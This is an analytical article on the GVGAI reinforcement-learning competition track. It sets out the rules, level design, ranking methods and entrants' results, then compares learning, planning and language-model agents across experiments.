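According to a surviving copy of the official 2018 rules on ecosyste.ms, the organisers released three games, with two levels of each, on 4 July and accepted entries until 29 July. Entrants could prepare on any games before the release, then train on the competition games for as long as they wanted. They used their own computers because training took too long for the organisers' server. After the deadline, the organisers ran each agent ten times on each of the three hidden levels of every game, with a limit of 100 milliseconds per action.

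Entrants received no feedback before the deadline. To estimate how their agent would perform on a new level, they had to keep one of the two practice levels out of training or write their own.

The 2020 edition kept this format. The organisers ran all the agents with the same script, and a play ended after 2,000 ticks unless the game had its own limit (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game Playing*).

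| | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 10, of which 9 counted | 3 | 3 |
| Practice levels per game | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden levels per game | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Training | 5 minutes per game | Private, no limit | Private, no limit |
| Plays per hidden level | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Plays that counted, per agent | 180 | 90 | 180 |

The newer rules score agents on how well they play after training, however long that training took. Slow learning is no longer a disadvantage, but having less computing power may be. A large gap between two agents' scores may therefore reflect a better algorithm or just more training. Entrants also knew the games in advance, so from 2018 the track tested only generalisation across levels.

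### How the organisers made the hidden levels

Until 2019 the hidden levels apparently had little in common with the practice levels. Hu and colleagues write that the organisers seem to have designed the two separately, and give this as one reason the track had produced no strong agents. An agent may act more or less at random when it meets a situation unlike anything in its training.

At least one exception occurred in 2018, when a hidden level of the Aliens variant closely resembled a practice level, as Perez-Liebana and colleagues point out. The organisers' DQN baseline averaged 61.5 points on that level, but only −1 and 0.3 on the game's other two hidden levels.

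For 2020 a human designer made all the hidden levels out of the practice levels, which have the numbers 0 and 1:

- Level 2 is level 0 with several tiles changed. In GoldDigger the designer altered most of the middle row, and the new obstacles make the level harder.
- Level 3 is level 1 with a single tile changed. In GoldDigger a jewel replaces an obstacle in the top right corner.
- Level 4 joins the top half of level 0 to the bottom half of level 1.

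The avatar's position changes too, so even level 3 differs from its source by more than the one tile.

This is a fairer test in some respects. Most of what surrounds the avatar looks like something from the practice levels, so an agent has a chance to use what it learned. All the levels of a game also appear to have had the same screen size, since Hu and colleagues could program their agent to recognise each game by its size. A standard neural network could therefore at least run on the hidden levels, which was not always true in 2018. Each hidden level also has a known source level, so researchers can compare an agent's results on both. If a designer instead draws a hidden level from scratch, researchers can't make this comparison, and a low score may only mean that the level is hard.

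Whether the test is also easier depends on the game. In GoldDigger, one version of the agent that Hu and colleagues built averaged 67.65 points on level 1 and 69.35 on level 3, so the changes did not lower its score. In WaterPuzzle, the maze with a key and a door, the experiments for the final version of their paper had several PPO agents that won level 1 in all 20 trials, but no learning agent scored a point on level 3. OLETS, a planning agent with the forward model, won level 3 in 10 of 20 trials, compared with 13 on level 1, so the level was not impossible.

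This is probably because WaterPuzzle involves no chance, so an agent can succeed on a practice level by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. The sequence fails if the avatar starts elsewhere or a wall blocks its way. Deriving the levels this way therefore helps agents that have learned to respond to their surroundings, but still shows which ones have learned only a route.

The test became narrower. An agent that does well on the 2020 levels can handle moderate changes to familiar maps but might still fail on a map by another designer. Higher scores in 2020 than in 2018 would therefore not have shown that agents had improved.

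### From results to a ranking

Because games score on such different scales, the organisers ranked the agents separately on each game and gave points for each position, rather than adding up the scores.

Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe the ranking rule for both the planning and the learning tracks. For each game, the organisers sort the entries by the share of plays they won. They break ties by score, then by the length of the games. The top ten entries receive 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, the same scale as in Formula One. The entry with the most points over all the games wins the competition.

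This scoring prevents one game with very large scores from deciding the overall ranking, but it ignores how much an agent won by. First place earns 7 points more than second, whether the leader won one more play or twenty more.

The final version of *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing*, by Hu and colleagues, gives a different ranking rule. Under this rule, the organisers rank agents on each level instead of each game, sort them first by average score, and award 25, 18, 15, 12 and 10 points to the top five only.

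The choice between wins and score can change who comes first. Imagine a game like Butterflies, in which a player who delays winning can collect more points. Agent A catches the butterflies as fast as it can. Agent B lets them multiply, which earns it more points but often costs it the game. Suppose each agent plays three hidden levels ten times, with these invented results:

| Level | Agent A | Agent B | First place, wins first | First place, score first |
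|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 wins, average score 20 | 3 wins, average score 60 | A | B |
| 3 | 6 wins, average score 18 | 2 wins, average score 45 | A | B |
| 4 | 0 wins, average score 12 | 0 wins, average score 30 | B | B |

If wins are compared first, A places first on two levels and second on one, for 25 + 25 + 18 = 68 points, and B gets 18 + 18 + 25 = 61. B places first on level 4 because neither agent wins a play there and B has the higher score. If scores are compared first, B places first on every level and beats A by 75 points to 54.

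The order also affects how an entrant should train an agent. An agent trained with the change in score as its reward will tend to play like B, which suits a contest that ranks by score first but not one that ranks by wins first.

### Which account is right?

Most of the evidence suggests that agents are ranked by wins first, then by score. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020) give this order for the learning track in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, and Lucas and Perez-Liebana helped to found the competition. In the first version of their paper, Hu and colleagues also rank agents on each level by win rate, then average score, then game length. The introduction to the final version still puts win rate before score, which contradicts the detailed rules later in the paper. The organisers may have changed the rule for 2021, but that edition drew no entries, so the change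 would not have affected any ranking.

The accounts also differ on whether the organisers ranked agents by game or by level. Hu and colleagues describe ranking by level in both versions of their paper, while Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe ranking by game in their 2018 survey. The organisers may well have switched from one method to the other. A strong result on one level counts for less when agents are ranked by level, because it brings first place on that level only. When agents are ranked by game, a few wins on one level can put an agent first for the whole game if the other agents win nothing.

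Whether wins or score were compared first probably mattered less in the 2020 results than the invented example suggests, because agents rarely won. Hu and colleagues list 19 wins in 1,080 plays by five entries and a random baseline. These six agents played nine levels, so at least 35 of their 54 win rates were zero. Among agents with no wins on a level, the score decided their order under either rule.

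The organisers probably gave agents that were still level after all the tie-breaks the full points for the higher place. None of these accounts describes the rule, but the published totals are higher than they would be without ties. Liu lists six agents for 2017, which without ties would share 88 points per game, or 792 over the nine games that counted. Their totals on the hidden levels add up to 918. In 2020 the top five places on nine levels should have yielded 720 points, but the six totals add up to 779. Ties must have been common in 2017, since even the best learning agents averaged exactly zero in one of the nine games.

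### Ten plays or twenty?

The final version of the paper by Hu and colleagues reports ten plays per hidden level. That makes 90 plays for an agent on nine levels, but the results count each agent's wins out of 180.

The first version states, both in the rules and beside the results, that the organisers ran every agent 20 times on each hidden level, which gives 9 × 20 = 180 runs. The number was 10 in 2017 and 2018, so the final version probably repeats the older rule by mistake.

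The extra plays make the win rate more reliable for agents that seldom win. An agent with a one-in-five chance of winning a level has about an 11% chance of winning none of 10 plays, but only about a 1% chance of winning none of 20. In a game without randomness, one play is enough to test an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation, because it wins either all 20 plays or none.

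## Who entered from 2017 to 2021, and how did they do?

Few people entered the learning track, and many of their agents ranked below a random agent that the organisers ran as a baseline. Any agent able to learn should beat this baseline, but it finished second in 2017 and 2020, and first in one of the two 2019 contests.

### 2017: a six-point win over a random agent

Four agents entered the first edition, three written in Java and one in Python. Liu lists them with two of the organisers' sample agents. The points come from the Formula One scale, and the practice-level column covers what Liu calls the "training set".

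| Agent | Method | Points, practice levels | Points, hidden levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| kkunan | Q-learning | 125 | 184 |
| Random (organisers) | Random actions | 154 | 178 |
| DontUnderestimateUchiha | Multi-armed bandit | 149 | 158 |
| sampleLearner (organisers) | Sarsa | 149 | 152 |
| ercumentilhan | Sarsa | 179 | 134 |
| YOLOBOT | Greedy movement towards objects | 132 | 112 |

The winner, by K. Kunanusont, was a very simple Q-learning agent. It represented the game using most of the available information about the avatar, but left out details such as health that vary too much between games. Its learning rate α was 0.05. Its discount γ was 0.8, so a reward ten ticks away counted for about a tenth as much as an immediate one. It chose a random action 10% of the time during training and always took its best-rated action on the hidden levels.

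kkunan finished 6 points ahead of the random agent, less than the 7-point gap between first and second place in a single game. If the two had swapped those places in one game that kkunan led, the random agent would have won the competition.

Kunanusont's other entry, DontUnderestimateUchiha, treated the choice of action as a multi-armed bandit problem. Such an agent tracks how much the score rises after each action and favours the actions with the best record, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. The method usually ignores what is on the screen. DontUnderestimateUchiha also acted at random 50% of the time at the start of a play, falling to 30% by tick 2,000. It still finished ahead of both Sarsa agents, which used information about their surroundings. The organisers' sampleLearner looked at a fixed-size square around the avatar, and ercumentilhan used a first-person view with a fixed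 range. Liu finds the Sarsa results surprisingly bad and suspects that arbitrary parameter settings and the very short training time were the cause.

YOLOBOT came last, although the original version was the most successful planning agent in GVGAI. Perez-Liebana and colleagues list it as the winner of four planning contests between 2015 and 2018. For the learning track, its developers had to replace the search through simulated futures with a rule that moved the avatar towards a chosen object. They also had to write their own model of what happens in collisions, and they blamed this model for the poor result.

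Agents' points on the practice levels had almost no relation to their points on the hidden levels. Ercumentilhan came first on the practice levels and fifth on the hidden ones, while kkunan went from last to first. An agent's points depend on how the others do, so kkunan did not necessarily play the hidden levels well. The random agent came second on both sets of levels, so most of the entries had apparently not learned even the levels they had practised.

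Liu also compares the best learning agent in each game with the best planning agent on the same hidden levels. The comparison excludes G1 because it had bugs.

| Game | Best planning score | Best learning score | Best learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2 | 109.00 | 31.50 | Random |
| G3 | 1.00 | 0 | All tied |
| G4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | kkunan |
| G5 | 216.00 | 1.00 | All tied |
| G6 | 5.60 | 3.45 | DontUnderestimateUchiha |
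| G7 | 31,696.10 | 29,371.95 | kkunan |
| G8 | 1,116.90 | 35.15 | kkunan |
| G9 | 1.00 | 0.05 | Random |
| G10 | 56.70 | 2.75 | sampleLearner |

A learning agent came close to the best planning score only in G7, where it reached 93%. In G5, G8 and G10 the best learning agents reached 5% or less. A gap was to be expected, because the planners had a simulator and the learning agents had five minutes of practice. It is more damaging that the random agent had the best learning score in two games, although in G9 that score was a single point in 20 plays. An agent that Dockhorn and Apeldoorn published a year later beat kkunan under the 2017 rules, but it also stayed far behind the planners.

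### 2018: two entries from Frankfurt

The second edition offered GVGAI Gym and unlimited private training but drew only two entries, a Q-learning agent and a Sarsa agent, both from one group at the Frankfurt University of Applied Science. The Sarsa agent took the whole screenshot as its input. The group trained each agent for 1,000 episodes on every level of every game, which took 48 hours. With two practice levels for each of three games, that is 6,000 episodes of about 29 seconds each.

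For comparison, the organisers ran the random agent, A2C, DQN, prioritised dueling DQN and OLETS, the planner that had won the first GVGAI competition in 2014. Prioritised dueling DQN refines DQN in several ways, including by replaying more often the experiences for which its predictions were furthest off. The table gives the average scores on the three hidden levels of each game, numbered 3, 4 and 5 in this edition.

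| Hidden level | OLETS (planner) | DQN | Prioritised dueling DQN | A2C | Random | Sarsa entry | Q-learning entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens variant, level 3 | 41.7 | 61.5 | 36.8 | 8.1 | −0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Aliens variant, level 4 | 48.6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | 1 | −1 |
| Aliens variant, level 5 | 3.1 | 0.3 | −2 | −2 | −0.1 | −1 | −2 |
| Lights On, levels 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
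| Lights On, level 5 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeceptiCoins variant, level 3 | 4.2 | Not run | Not run | Not run | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| DeceptiCoins variant, level 4 | 8.1 | Not run | Not run | Not run | 0.7 | 3 | 0 |
| DeceptiCoins variant, level 5 | 14 | Not run | Not run | Not run | 2.7 | 2 | 2 |

The official ranking put the Sarsa entry first, the Q-learning entry second and the random agent third, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. The random agent outscored the Q-learning entry on all six levels of the Aliens and DeceptiCoins variants, and it outscored the Sarsa entry on four of them. The entries may have won more plays, since the rules compare wins before scores, or the organisers may have placed their baseline below the real entrants. The published results do not include wins, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

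DQN's score of 61.5 is almost 20 points higher than that of a planner with a simulator, but it came on the hidden level that closely resembled a practice level. The next level is a better test, because OLETS showed that plenty of points were available by scoring 48.6, while DQN scored −1. The last level is less informative about learning, since even OLETS scored only 3.1. The other two neural networks also scored best on the familiar-looking level and got −1 on the next. Liu's description of the baselines' performance on this game's test levels as outstanding therefore fits only one of the three levels.

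In Lights On, no learning agent scored on any hidden level. OLETS also failed on two of the three, so the puzzle was hard even for an agent with a simulator. In the DeceptiCoins variant, OLETS beat all three ranked agents on every level.

### 2019: the random agent wins

Hu and colleagues report two contests for 2019. In the second, the random agent placed first with 9 wins, ahead of an entry called mballa, which had 20 wins.

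The competition rewards placings rather than margins, so an agent can rank below one that has fewer than half as many wins. If mballa got most of its wins on one or two levels, they did little for its ranking, and the random agent could place above it on other levels with an occasional win or a few points. If the organisers compared average scores before wins, as described in one account of the rules, mballa's wins would have counted for even less.

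Random play also has an advantage over a badly trained agent. In later experiments by Hu and colleagues, agents that always chose their best-rated action got stuck on unfamiliar maps, for example by repeatedly walking into a wall. A random agent eventually wanders off and may come across something valuable.

### 2020: one agent above random

The first version of Hu and colleagues' paper lists five entries for 2020, when the contest took place at two conferences. Most entrants used ready-made algorithms from the Stable Baselines libraries.

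| Rank | Agent | Training | Points | Wins in 180 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Xybb | DQN for each game, on both practice levels and some handmade variants of them | 189 | 10 |
| 2 | Random | None | 149 | 4 |
| 3 | Visionpack2 | Two DQNs for GoldDigger, one per practice level; random in the other games | 129 | 2 |
| 4 | Elianentity | DQN on one GoldDigger level; random in the other games | 109 | 0 |
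| 5 | Visionpack3 | PPO for GoldDigger; ACER, an actor-critic method, on one WaterPuzzle level; random in TreasureKeeper | 102 | 1 |
| 6 | Visionpack | PPO for each game, on one practice level | 101 | 2 |

Three of the five entries did not try to learn every game. Elianentity and Visionpack2 trained only for GoldDigger and played at random in the other two games. Both finished below the random agent, so, luck aside, they must have done worse than it in GoldDigger. Visionpack trained for all three games, but on only one level of each, and came last. The more elaborate Visionpack2 used an image classifier to choose which of its two networks would play a hidden GoldDigger level.

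Only Xybb beat the random agent. Its wins alone are weak evidence that it was better. If 14 wins were split by chance between two equally good agents, one of them would get at least ten about 18% of the time. Its 40-point lead is more convincing because it also reflects scores.

In the final version of their paper, Hu and colleagues call Xybb a baseline built on their own method, which gives the network a close-up of the avatar's surroundings as well as the whole screen. The first version lists Xybb among the entries the competition received. The paper comes from the group that organised the competition, and Yang Tao, a co-author of the first version, designed the 2020 games. If the final version is right, Xybb was not an outside entry, and no outside entrant beat random play in 2020. The names of the three Visionpack agents also suggest that a single team submitted them, which would leave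 only two outside teams.

Planning agents show how much better an agent could do on these levels. Hu and colleagues ran four of them 20 times on each of the nine hidden levels, the same number of plays as in the competition. Adding up their results gives these totals:

| Agent | GoldDigger | TreasureKeeper | WaterPuzzle | All 180 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 41 | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| Random search | 1 | 33 | 5 | 39 |
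| Monte Carlo tree search | 2 | 28 | 6 | 36 |
| Rolling horizon evolution | 3 | 18 | 10 | 31 |
| Random agent, no simulator | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

OLETS won ten times as many plays as Xybb. Even random search, which needs no training and just tries random plans in the simulator, won almost four times as many as Xybb. The levels were therefore winnable, although agents rarely won TreasureKeeper's level 3, where the four planners together won only 3 of their 80 plays.

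### 2021 and afterwards

The organisers prepared three new games for 2021 and trained a baseline agent, Arcane. Nobody entered, so Hu and colleagues compared Arcane with planning agents instead.

No later edition is on record. The competition had by then moved to the IEEE Conference on Games. The conference's *Competitions* page for 2026 lists nine contests and does not mention GVGAI. Two are for agents built on large language models, one playing the word game Codenames and the other a fighting game.

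### Why the agents did badly

The five-minute training limit is the most convincing explanation for the weak results in 2017. Liu cites both the limit and the difficulty of the hidden levels, as do Perez-Liebana and colleagues. Only one agent beat random play even on the practice levels, which suggests that training time mattered more than the change of level. From 2018, entrants could train for as long as they liked. The Frankfurt agents had 48 hours of training but still scored below the random agent on most of the levels where any of the three scored at all. A thousand episodes per level may have been too few, but the rules allowed the group to run more.

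Hu and colleagues blame the earlier test levels, which differed from the practice levels in screen size and layout. The organisers' neural networks could not play DeceptiCoins in 2018 because of its screen size. But screen size cannot explain the networks' scores of zero in Lights On, which they did play, or the results of 2020, when all levels of a game appear to have had the same size.

The difference in layout probably did more harm. DQN's fall from 61.5 to −1 in 2018 is what one would expect from an agent that had learned little beyond its practice levels. The organisers then made the 2020 levels out of the practice levels, and the entries still did badly. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because most of the 2020 agents had trained on only part of the practice material. Several had seen only one map of a game, so they could not tell which features belonged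 to the game and which to that level.

In the first version of their paper, Hu and colleagues also suggest that earlier entries failed because they learned from raw screenshots of the whole screen. That cannot be true of the 2017 entries, none of which used screenshots. It may well be true of the Frankfurt Sarsa agent, since the simplest form of Sarsa relies on a table of estimates, which does not work with screenshots. Hu and colleagues' own experiments tested a separate question, whether a different form of input helps a neural network.

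The software may be a fifth cause, as Torrado and colleagues suggested. Liu calls GVGAI Gym more user-friendly than the 2017 interface and says that it lets entrants concentrate on their algorithms. There is little direct evidence either way. Several people managed to submit agents through the 2017 interface, and the better software did not bring more entries or clearly better results in 2018. GVGAI Gym was still slow, so long training runs needed a lot of computing time.

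The reasons for the agents' poor results varied by year. The 2017 agents had too little time to learn anything. Those of 2018 and 2020 had time but mostly learned from one or two maps, which prepared them poorly for a third.

### Why so few people entered

The short learning time and limited advance information made the learning track "(in retrospect) too challenging" and led to few entries, according to *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020). The report, written for the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, reviewed GVGAI among other platforms for game-playing agents. Simon Lucas was one of the competition's founders and had helped to run it since 2014.

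This explanation fits the 2017 rules much better than the later ones. Two years before the report came out, the organisers removed the time limit and began publishing the games in advance, yet the number of entries fell from four to two that year. Some potential entrants may not have realised how much had changed. The conference page, IEEE CIG's *Competitions* (2018), still described the goal as an agent that could play "without knowing which games are to be played", although the rules gave entrants the three games about a month before the deadline.

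The effort required probably mattered too. The planning competition had attracted far more entries, and its agents needed no training. A student could adapt the sample planner and see it win some games the same day. From 2018 on, a learning entrant had to train a network for each game on their own computer, using slow software, and then had a good chance of finishing below an agent that chose its actions at random.

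Other GVGAI tracks were short of entrants too. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that the level generation track had four participants in 2016 and a single submission in 2017, after which the organisers cancelled it. The rule generation track had no entrants. Those tracks didn't require entrants to train an agent in five minutes or cope with mismatched screens, so part of the explanation may be that most of GVGAI's followers wrote planning agents.

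## How well do learning algorithms play levels they have practised?

Learning algorithms can play a practised level well if random moves soon lead them to a reward. On some of these levels they have matched or beaten planning agents that had a simulator. If a level gives no points until the player wins, learning algorithms often fail to learn to win it.

The organisers ranked agents on hidden levels, so the competition results do not clearly show how well agents play levels they have practised. Other researchers have tested agents on their training levels, so an unfamiliar map cannot explain the agents' failures in those tests.

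### Experiments before the track opened

In *Neuroevolution for General Video Game Playing*, Samothrakis, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2015) trained agents on ten games. Each agent had a value function, which rates how promising a game state is. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many slightly different value functions and moves towards the ones that score best, whereas Q-learning corrects the ratings after every move.

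They tested two kinds of value function, a weighted sum and a neural network, and combined each with two ways of choosing actions. With ε-greedy, the agent usually takes the best-rated action but sometimes a random one. With softmax, it may take any action but is more likely to take a higher-rated one. Over 1,000 plays of each game, the agents' average scores rose in eight of the ten games. A rising score is a modest standard, because an agent can score more without ever winning.

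Kunanusont and colleagues trained the first GVGAI agent meant to learn from the screen, a version of DQN. For speed, their experiments replaced real screenshots with a simplified picture drawn from the sprites' positions. It had one pixel per grid cell and a random colour for each kind of sprite, so the network did not have to learn what a sprite looks like. They trained the agent separately on each game and set no time limits.

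The comparison agent was GVGAI's sample Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) agent, a planner that simulates many possible futures and explores the promising ones further. It had the usual 40 milliseconds per move and no practice on the levels.

| Game | DQN agent, with practice | MCTS planner, 100 plays |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-world | Found the shortest route (16 steps) within 60 plays | Won 79%, in 23 steps at best |
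| Grid-world with traps | Won more often over time | Never won |
| Escape, level 3 | Won at most 3 of 5 plays after 350 practice plays | Never won |
| Labyrinth | Never won | Won 15% |
| Labyrinth with items to collect | Won more often over time | Won 57% |
| Aliens | Won more often over time | Won 72% |
| Sheriff | Never won, but its score rose | Won 94% |
| Eggomania | Its score rose | Won 1% |

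The learning agent did best where a fixed sequence of moves wins. In Escape and the grid-world with traps, it could find such a sequence over many plays, while the planner had to find it within a single play. The planner was much better at Sheriff, where enemies surround the player and shoot at random. It could avoid bullets by simulating the next few moves, but the learning agent had to learn from experience which bullets were dangerous.

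The two versions of Labyrinth are the most direct test of how rewards affect performance. In the original, the player moves through a maze of long corridors and scores only at the exit. Kunanusont and colleagues added items that give points along the way. With these items, the DQN agent began to win and the planner's win rate almost quadrupled. If the items lay mostly along the correct route, however, they also marked the way to the exit. The experiment therefore shows that well-placed rewards help, but not that frequent rewards help in general.

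### Three algorithms on eight games

Torrado and colleagues ran a broader test in 2018 with GVGAI Gym and real screenshots. They chose eight games that ranged from easy to very hard for planning agents, and trained DQN, prioritised dueling DQN and A2C on the first level of each. All three used the Atari network described earlier.

Each algorithm trained for one million frames per game, for a total of 24 million across the experiment. The researchers adjusted a few settings to suit this short training run. For example, the two DQNs started learning after only 1,000 actions and kept a memory of 50,000 past experiences to learn from.

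A2C divided its million frames among 12 workers, each playing its own copy of the game for about 83,000 frames. The workers share one network, which gives every action a probability. Since each worker draws its actions at random from these probabilities, the 12 copies soon diverge, and the agent learns from 12 different situations at once. If one worker finds a reward by chance, training makes the actions that led to it more likely for all of them. A single agent that keeps repeating poor actions may go a long time without finding a reward. Running the copies in parallel also made training about five times as fast as with DQN.

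The table compares the scores with those of a random agent and three types of planner. The genetic algorithm evolves sequences of moves in the simulator. Iterative Width searches through simulated futures and discards states that contain nothing new.

| Game | DQN | Prioritised dueling DQN | A2C | Genetic algorithm | MCTS | Iterative Width | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 75 | 74 | 77 | 80.4 | 72.6 | 80.2 | 52 |
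| Wait For Breakfast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Frogs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 1 | −2 |
| Missile Command | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2.6 | −3 | 6.8 | −2.2 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 800 | 1,200 | 435 | 638.2 | 224.6 | 17.2 |
| Boulder Dash | 2.5 | 5 | 15.5 | 3.4 | 16.4 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| Zelda | 4.2 | 4.2 | 6 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 7.6 | −5.2 |
| Superman | 500 | 0 | 800 | 157 | 6,699 | 130.2 | 4 |

A2C had the highest score of the three learning algorithms in five games and tied for the highest in two. The best learning score beat the best planning score in Missile Command and Seaquest, equalled it in Wait For Breakfast, and came close in Aliens, Boulder Dash and Zelda. The learning agents fell well short of the best planning score only in Frogs and Superman.

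### Why rewards matter so much

In Frogs, an agent scores its only point by reaching the exit across a dangerous road, and none of the learning agents ever won. An agent has to reach the exit by accident before it can learn how to get there. If only one sequence of ten moves led there, an agent choosing at random among five actions would find it about once in ten million plays. Frogs has many winning routes, so the odds are better, but a million frames were still not enough.

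A planner with a simulator does not need intermediate points if it can search far enough ahead to find a win. Both the genetic algorithm and Iterative Width won Frogs every time.

Torrado and colleagues describe the game as scoring 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, but the random agent averaged −2, so players can also lose points, most likely when a vehicle hits them. The learning agents scored 0, so they probably did learn something. They seem to have learned to stay out of danger, which makes them unlikely to reach the exit because it is across a road.

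Wait For Breakfast also gives just one point, for winning, yet all three learning algorithms mastered it. The player has to sit at the right table when the waiter serves breakfast and stay there briefly. Little else in the room changes, so an agent that wanders long enough will sit in the right place by chance, and it can then repeat what it did. A game's difficulty therefore depends less on how often it gives rewards than on how likely random play is to reach the first one.

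Seaquest rewards the player much more often, and A2C scored 1,200 there, compared with 638.2 for the best planner. The player shoots enemies, rescues divers and must return to the surface every 25 ticks. Torrado and colleagues write in one passage that the learning agents easily learned this sequence of tasks, but in another that none of them seemed to chase the diver. A2C may have earned most of its points by surviving and shooting.

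Frequent rewards can also mislead an agent. In Boulder Dash, the player digs through earth to collect diamonds, but taking a diamond makes a rock fall towards the player, which kills an agent that stands still. Early in training, an agent rarely makes the right next move, so it may learn to avoid diamonds. Both versions of DQN mostly learned to stay alive without collecting them. A2C trains with 12 workers, and all of them benefit if one makes the right move. It learned to take diamonds and move away, and its score was still rising when training ended.

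Missile Command has a similar trap. Four fireballs attack three bases, and a player who saves all three gets 8 points. Two of the fireballs head for the same base, so saving it takes very precise play, and a few mistakes reduce the score to 5. The agents' scores settled at about 5.

Superman is hard to learn because capturing a villain earns nothing until the player delivers him to jail, and many other characters change the scene at random in the meantime. The agents sometimes found a good pattern of play but could not repeat it.

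### How far the comparison can be trusted

Torrado and colleagues call their comparison of learning agents with planners "apples and oranges". The learning agents had trained for hours on a game the planners had never seen, but only the planners had a simulator. A higher score for one type of agent therefore shows only that its advantage was more useful in that game, not that its method is better.

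The planning scores come from an earlier experiment in *Matching Games and Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2016), in which 23 agents each played every level of 49 games five times. All 32 random and planning scores in the table are multiples of 0.2, as averages of five whole-number scores would be, so Torrado and colleagues probably used only the five plays of the first level. This makes the comparison fairer, but averages of only five plays depend heavily on chance.

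The learning scores are even less certain, because each algorithm had only one training run per game. Torrado and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on how a run began and recommended several runs. *Superstition in the Network* later trained five A2C agents per game from different random starts.

They also describe no separate test after training, and they report that no agent could keep up a perfect score. Prioritised dueling DQN's 8 points in Missile Command may therefore be a temporary peak. The Superman figures are the least reliable. Under the published rules, each rescue or arrest earns 1 point, and catching all the villains earns another 1,000. MCTS averaged 6,699, but none of the 23 agents that Bontrager and colleagues tested ever won the game, so either the rules or the scores are probably wrong.

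Scores also don't show how often an agent won. In Zelda, the player finds a key, avoids or kills monsters and leaves through a door. Torrado and colleagues consider Zelda a good game for reinforcement learning because each of these steps affects the score. But an agent can score points for the key and a few monsters without ever reaching the door.

### What later algorithms have changed

Later experiments on GVGAI and similar VGDL games show that deep reinforcement learning can win levels it has practised, but often only after a lot of practice. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues tested two improved variants of DQN, Double DQN and Rainbow, on 90 games, some taken directly from GVGAI. Double DQN corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate future rewards, and Rainbow combines several such refinements.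 The agents had up to a million steps to work through each game's levels.

In Zelda, Double DQN won four levels within 100,000 steps but never won the fifth. In a variant with three keys instead of one, it needed 800,000 steps to reach the third level and got no further. It learned Butterflies faster, winning the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps, but failed on the last because the obstacles were slightly different. Rainbow, which learns Atari games considerably faster than Double DQN, did no better on average. Tsividis and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people usually finish these games within 1,000 actions, when both algorithms are still moving at random.

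Careful tuning has not removed the problem. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried 256 combinations of settings for Double DQN on each of 12 game variants. Zelda is the only one of these that Torrado and colleagues also used. An agent had to win a level twice in a row before moving on to the next. Across all its runs, Double DQN solved 28% of the levels, while human players solved 75%.

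Botos and colleagues also tested EfficientZero V2, which learns its own forward model from experience and plans with it. It too needed far more practice than people before its first wins. Once it had won a level, however, it typically took only 40 steps to win it again, compared with 32 for people and 189 for Double DQN.

The largest change came when Botos and colleagues gave the same games to large reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models received each state as text, with colours in place of meaningful names, and some general hints about grid games. They had to work out the rules by playing. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65% of the levels without any training on the games, and the weakest solved 11%. Several models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. These models start with a great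 deal of knowledge from their training text, which an untrained network lacks, so their results do not show that learning from rewards alone has become easier.

A newer comparison, *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), includes three of Torrado's games and counts wins instead of points. Each agent played five levels of each game five times.

| Game | DQN | PPO | OLETS (planner) | Gemini 3 Flash (language model) |
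|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 56% | 64% | 100% | 80% |
| Boulder Dash | 0% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Zelda | 0% | 8% | 76% | 76% |

Li and colleagues used standard settings for DQN and PPO without tuning them, and their list of settings omits the length of training. The zeros may therefore be due more to the training than to the algorithms, especially in Zelda, where Double DQN had won four levels in the earlier experiment. Balla and colleagues likewise found that results in Zelda depended on the practice levels. They trained agents on pairs of levels, and only one pair produced agents that consistently completed both.

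The nine language models in this comparison had an advantage over the learning agents because their instructions explained the rules in plain English, but none of them won a single play of Boulder Dash. This suggests that knowing the rules is not enough in a game where one careless dig can trap the player under the rocks. Stronger language models have come out since and may do better.

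## Do agents trained on some levels of a game play new ones?

Agents trained on only one or two levels of a game usually fail on new ones. Balla and colleagues tested this in conditions close to those of the learning track, and most of their agents won often on familiar levels but rarely on new ones. Two years earlier, in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Niels Justesen and colleagues had tried to solve this problem by using a program to build a new level for every episode. Their agents could then play levels they had never seen, but in some games only if the same program had built those levels.

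### Three versions of A2C

Balla and colleagues used four games: Missile Command, Zelda, Seaquest and the Aliens variant from the 2018 competition. They trained each agent on one or two levels of a game for 50 million frames, then tested it on all five levels with no further learning. They repeated the training three times from different random starts and ran each trained agent 20 times on every level.

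Each agent used one of three versions of A2C. Plain A2C had much the same network as in earlier experiments, with three convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer.

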